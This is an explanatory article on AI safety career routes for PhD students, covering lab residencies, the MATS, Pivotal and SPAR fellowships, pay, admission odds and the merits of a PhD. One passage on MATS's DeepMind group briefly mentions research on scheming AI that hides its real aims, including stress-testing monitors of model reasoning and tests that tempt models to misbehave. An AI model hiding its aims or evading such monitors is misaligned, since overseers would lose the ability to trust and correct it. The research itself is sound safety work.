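Anthropic's Residency is for established technical leaders and lasts six weeks, three months or six months. It took applications until late November and didn't require a background in machine learning. Anthropic's UK advertisement (2026) covers teams in safety and alignment, security, and machine-learning systems. Residents work with frontier models and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year in the US, far more than fellows.

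Anthropic's reason is that as models improve, the most important skills in AI research are increasingly setting a research agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in quantitative fields often have these skills already. This should worry PhD students a little. If AI agents can write the code and run the experiments, a junior researcher whose main strength is running experiments has less to offer, and students usually learn to choose good problems late in a PhD, if at all.

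There is little evidence so far that Anthropic has moved its hiring away from junior people. The Fellows Program started with a dozen or so places, now has more than 200 past participants, and is still recruiting. Anthropic describes the Residency as an adaptation of that program for established leaders, not as a replacement. Its interest in experienced people from other fields is not new either, since the 2024 residency asked for significant research or engineering experience and the fellowship pilot focused on mid-career professionals. OpenAI, meanwhile, spent the spring recruiting undergraduates for permanent research jobs.

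For now, the Residency looks like an additional program. The number of residents would be better evidence of a shift than the stated reason for hiring them, but Anthropic hasn't published that number. A fall in the number of fellows, or in the share of fellows who get jobs, would be even stronger evidence.

Residents could also affect students more immediately. Sara Price, Ethan Perez and Samuel Marks are potential mentors for the Residency and were also listed for the 2026 fellowships. Each can supervise only a limited number of people, so mentoring a resident, such as a physics professor, leaves less time for fellows.

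## How students weigh a placement against a safety fellowship or an academic safety group

Lab researchers also mentor people outside their own companies' programs, many of them through MATS, a nonprofit fellowship in Berkeley and London. MATS is the largest program of its kind, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. For a PhD student, it is probably the closest substitute for a placement because it offers a summer of full-time research with someone from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though the student isn't employed by any of them.

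### MATS, Pivotal and SPAR

MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80 percent of applicants in recent cohorts got one. They can do the extension in Berkeley, in London or remotely, so a student might be able to do it from their own university.

MATS's unsigned analysis of its summer round, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7 percent. Most applications never reached a mentor. Of the 804 people who applied to particular mentors, about 16 percent received an offer. Applications for summer 2027 open on December 17.

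Pivotal is smaller and shorter, with about 25 fellows who spend nine weeks in London, each with an outside mentor. It typically accepts around 3 percent of applicants. SPAR, an unpaid, part-time online program, is much easier to get into. The *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* puts the chance of acceptance at roughly 20 percent for someone who applied to three to five projects in fall 2025. It advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to skip programs at this level and try the top fellowships or permanent jobs. SPAR makes more sense for a physics student who wants a first safety project and can't leave their university for a summer.

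### Working with lab researchers from outside

In MATS's largest mentor group, the summer begins with an Anthropic-run session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organizations pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying out ideas and then submit their preferences. From the second week, a fellow's main supervisor is usually the person who pitched their project. The two meet weekly, and fellows on some projects also meet each other daily.

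MATS also has a Google DeepMind group in London, whose mentors propose projects on risks from scheming AI, meaning AI that hides its real aims. A fellow might stress-test a system for monitoring a model's written reasoning, or build a test that gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. Fellows work in teams of two or three, with weekly guidance, and make most of the small decisions themselves. The topics overlap heavily with those of ASAT, DeepMind's main safety team, so a student could learn a lot about how that team thinks without joining it.

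Google DeepMind encourages ASAT members who value outside research to advise people outside the company, partly because some of the team's ideas are better pursued outside a lab. A student with offers from both Google and MATS should therefore check whether Google's project is better done inside a lab or outside one.

Tomek Korbak and Micah Carroll, OpenAI mentors at MATS, let PhD students use their paper in a thesis and aim to submit it to a top machine-learning conference. Some fellowships fit less well with a PhD. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one person reported that leaving to work on something unrelated had slightly affected their relationship with their PhD supervisor. Another, however, was back at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project.

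### Academic safety groups

Some students do safety research at their university and apply to a lab afterwards. Rohin Shah, who now leads ASAT, began a PhD at UC Berkeley in 2014 on program synthesis, which means writing software automatically. Shah became convinced that safe AI was important and joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley's AI safety group, in the fourth year of the PhD, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. Shah finished in 2020 and went to DeepMind, so a third-year student who has just become interested in safety isn't necessarily late.

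Korbak's PhD at the University of Sussex was on training models from human feedback. Korbak was also a visiting researcher at New York University with Ethan Perez, Sam Bowman and Kyunghyun Cho, then worked at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute before joining OpenAI. Visiting another university may be a good option for a student whose own department has nobody working on safety.

These are success stories, and students who did similar work and never got a lab job are harder to find. But Shah and Korbak did at least part of their safety research in universities before they worked at a lab, so a placement is not the only route to a lab job.

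### Pay and conditions

Google quotes an annual salary, OpenAI an hourly wage, and the fellowships a stipend. The table converts them to pay for a whole term, before tax.

| | Google student researcher (US) | MATS, summer 2027 | Pivotal | PhD in a safety group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Unknown | About 5% in 2026 | About 3% | Varies by department |
| Pay for the term | $27,000–36,000 for 12 weeks | $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing and food | About $10,000 for 9 weeks | The normal PhD stipend |
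| Pay per week | $2,270–3,020 | $1,600 | About $1,100 | Varies |
| Internal access | Probably some | Probably none | Probably none | None |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the topic | High | High | High |
| Visa support | Not stated | Yes for the US, no for London | Not stated | Usually, through the university |
| Path to a job | No conversion | References, contacts, possible extension | References, contacts, possible extension | Ordinary applications |

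The Google figures assume full-time work at the $118,000 to $157,000 a year that Google advertised for fall 2026. A student who stayed 24 weeks would earn twice as much, and one who worked four days a week would probably earn less. OpenAI's systems internship paid $67 an hour, or about $34,800 for 13 weeks at 40 hours a week.

MATS paid a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026 and has since raised it. It also covers travel, housing and meals, and gives each fellow $24,000 for computing. The housing and meals are worth about $7,000 over the summer to a student who would otherwise spend $2,500 a month on rent and food. Added to the new stipend, that comes to roughly $26,000, close to the bottom of Google's range. Money is a fairly weak reason to prefer a short placement at Google, though a six-month one would pay a lot more in total.

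The pay listed for Pivotal is an estimate. Its guide for applicants, *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, values the fellowship at £7,500, or £9,500 for senior fellows. The table uses the lower figure and assumes $1.30 to the pound.

Visas can determine which option a student chooses. MATS arranges J-1 visas, which are for exchange visitors to the United States, but offers no visa support for London, where its DeepMind group is based. A student from India, for example, might get into that group and still have to arrange permission to work in Britain.

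Students should settle whether they can publish their work before they start. At a university, a student mostly needs a supervisor's agreement and then has to get the paper through peer review. Pivotal fellows keep ownership of their research, and fellows in MATS's largest group usually become first or joint first author of a paper. ASAT, by contrast, hasn't published most of its work on mitigations. This may be the right decision for safety, and a safeguard in a real product could do more good than a paper that nobody uses. A student who needs thesis chapters could ask the host to agree that they can publish part of the project, perhaps experiments on an open model, whatever happens to the rest.

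### The odds of getting at least one offer

Suppose a third-year student applies to Anthropic's fellowship, Pivotal and MATS, which accept roughly 1.6, 3 and 5 percent of applicants. If the results were independent, the chance of three rejections would be 0.984 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 91 percent, leaving about a 9 percent chance of at least one offer.

The results aren't independent, because all three programs see much the same CV, papers and references. If the programs ranked applicants identically, anyone admitted to the most selective one would get into all three, and the chance of at least one offer would be only 5 percent. An average applicant's chance is probably between 5 and 9 percent.

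But a third-year PhD student in machine learning may be well above average. If a first-author paper and a good reference tripled the chance at each program, the same calculation would give about 26 percent. A student with no research code and no evidence of interest in safety could have a chance well below 5 percent. Students can't tell from the published rates which group they are in, though they might learn this from a safety researcher's feedback.

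Selection is also noisy. MATS (2026) analyzed several of the program's cohorts and found that application information explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did as fellows. An applicant who blogs as yeedrag got a perfect score on that test but no offer from MATS. Yeedrag did get into ERA, and believes that about 1 percent of applicants there receive offers. Yeedrag also got into Astra, another fellowship, after a 30-minute interview with David Lindner of Google DeepMind.

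That search took about 60 hours across seven programs, including 22 hours on MATS alone. Later applications were quicker because many programs ask similar questions. For a PhD student, 60 hours is a week and a half of work, which seems worthwhile for a reasonable chance at a funded summer with a good mentor. Spending three months away from a thesis that is going well could be a much bigger sacrifice, so it makes sense to consider that before applying.

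### How much a program helps a career

In January, MATS (2026) reported that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Its website now puts the figure at 75 percent for people who took part before 2026. The two figures may cover slightly different people and jobs, so the drop might not mean much.

Neither figure measures how many alumni would be working in safety if they had never heard of MATS. The program accepts about one in twenty applicants, most of whom already want this career. In the 2024 survey, which 46 percent of alumni from the first four programs answered, 30 percent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that determined might well have found another way into the field. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, a rough analysis of about 600 alumni from several fellowships, also found that around 80 percent were still in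 AI safety, so a high rate isn't unique to MATS.

A comparison group would help a lot in measuring a fellowship's effect. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 63 people highly enough for the waitlist but not for an immediate offer. Selection is noisy, so many of them were probably about as good as the last people admitted. MATS could check where the fellows and the waitlisted people who never got a place are working two years later. If 75 percent of the fellows and 70 percent of the others had safety jobs, the program would have raised the share by about five percentage points. It could still have helped people find better jobs, or find them sooner. No major safety fellowship seems to have published such a comparison, and there seems to be none for student placements at the labs.

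In the 2024 survey, MATS asked alumni what had helped them progress through job applications. Of those who answered, 49 percent said the program had improved their research or technical skills, and 38 percent credited achievements that an employer could easily recognize. The split was similar in a 2025 MATS survey, where 32 people named skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Both surveys were voluntary, and people whose careers went well were probably more likely to respond.

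Whether skills or signals matter more depends on the student. A fourth-year student with three good papers on interpretability can already do the research, and may benefit mainly from a reference from someone a lab trusts. A physicist who has never trained a language model needs the skills more, and could get them from any program with a good mentor, even one without a prestigious name. A Google placement probably sends a strong signal too, but nobody has measured how much it adds for a student who was already good enough to get one.

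### Whether to finish the PhD

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argue in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that a doctorate is usually the best training for a research lead, someone who thinks up research directions and decides which are worth pursuing. Testing an idea may take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often judge it in a meeting, so a student who proposes an idea every week gets far more practice than someone working alone. Gleave and colleagues don't recommend a PhD for most safety jobs, and they think people who want to excel at running experiments will learn faster as engineers on a strong team.

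*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German PhD in technical AI safety, makes nearly the opposite claim about feedback. Projects take months or years, students often work alone, and a supervisor may not know their exact topic. The author also thinks most academic papers have no effect on the world, partly because people outside the companies don't know which problems are urgent. Students lack the computing power for some of the most important work, and many are unhappy.

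Much of this disagreement is about the supervisor, and both sides agree that a good mentor matters enormously. The shortage of computing power limits research on some topics much more than others. Bhalgat's *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* lists theory, benchmark design and probing models for alignment among the areas where universities remain valuable. One reader responded to the case against PhDs by arguing that a doctorate is also the easiest research funding to get, and that students can do fellowships along the way.

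Gleave and colleagues accept one of the main criticisms of a PhD, that it does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. They suggest filling the gap by going to safety conferences, working from a safety hub or interning on a lab's safety team. This is probably the best argument for a placement in the middle of a PhD, because students can find out which problems the lab cares about while they still have a couple of years to work on them.

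The other big worry is time. Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes about five years, which looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI sooner. The argument is weaker for a third-year student, who has perhaps two years left and would be giving up a nearly finished degree. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* puts more weight on how well a particular PhD suits the student. A student who is learning quickly from a good supervisor should probably stay even if the pace of AI makes them nervous, and a miserable student has good reason to leave whatever they expect from AI.

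Leaving a PhD doesn't have to be final. The author who quit had decided, before starting, to reconsider the PhD later, and thinks many more students should quit. A leave of absence, like Carroll's from Berkeley, is a more cautious option. If the university allows it, a student can take a lab job, see whether the work is as important as it looked from outside, and still return to the degree.

### Drawing talent out of universities

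*美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* (张) reports that Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, expects most colleagues who went to AI labs on leave to stay there. The concern is that fewer good researchers will be left to teach students and publish work that anyone can use. Safety research would also have fewer experts outside the labs who could criticize them.

In 2011, new AI PhDs went to companies and universities in about equal numbers, but by 2022 about 71 percent went to companies and 20 percent to universities, according to Stanford University figures cited in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. The article also reports on a working paper that followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the US. Those under 40 were roughly six times as likely to leave a university as older colleagues, and about 70 percent of those who moved were still at a company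 five years later.

Some of them leave because they can't do the research at a university. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor, joined DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research required. More public money for computing might keep some of these people in universities. Swiss universities have built Apertus, a language model with open weights, data and development process. Schneier presents it in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* as a more modest alternative to competing with the frontier labs.

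A university loses much less when a student takes a placement than when a professor leaves, and it could even benefit. Gonzalez's ideal is a cycle in which academics learn from industry and bring that knowledge back to their students. Google's student researchers are fairly well placed to bring knowledge back, since the company prefers people who will return to their degrees. Whether they can share what they learned depends partly on how much of it Google lets them publish.
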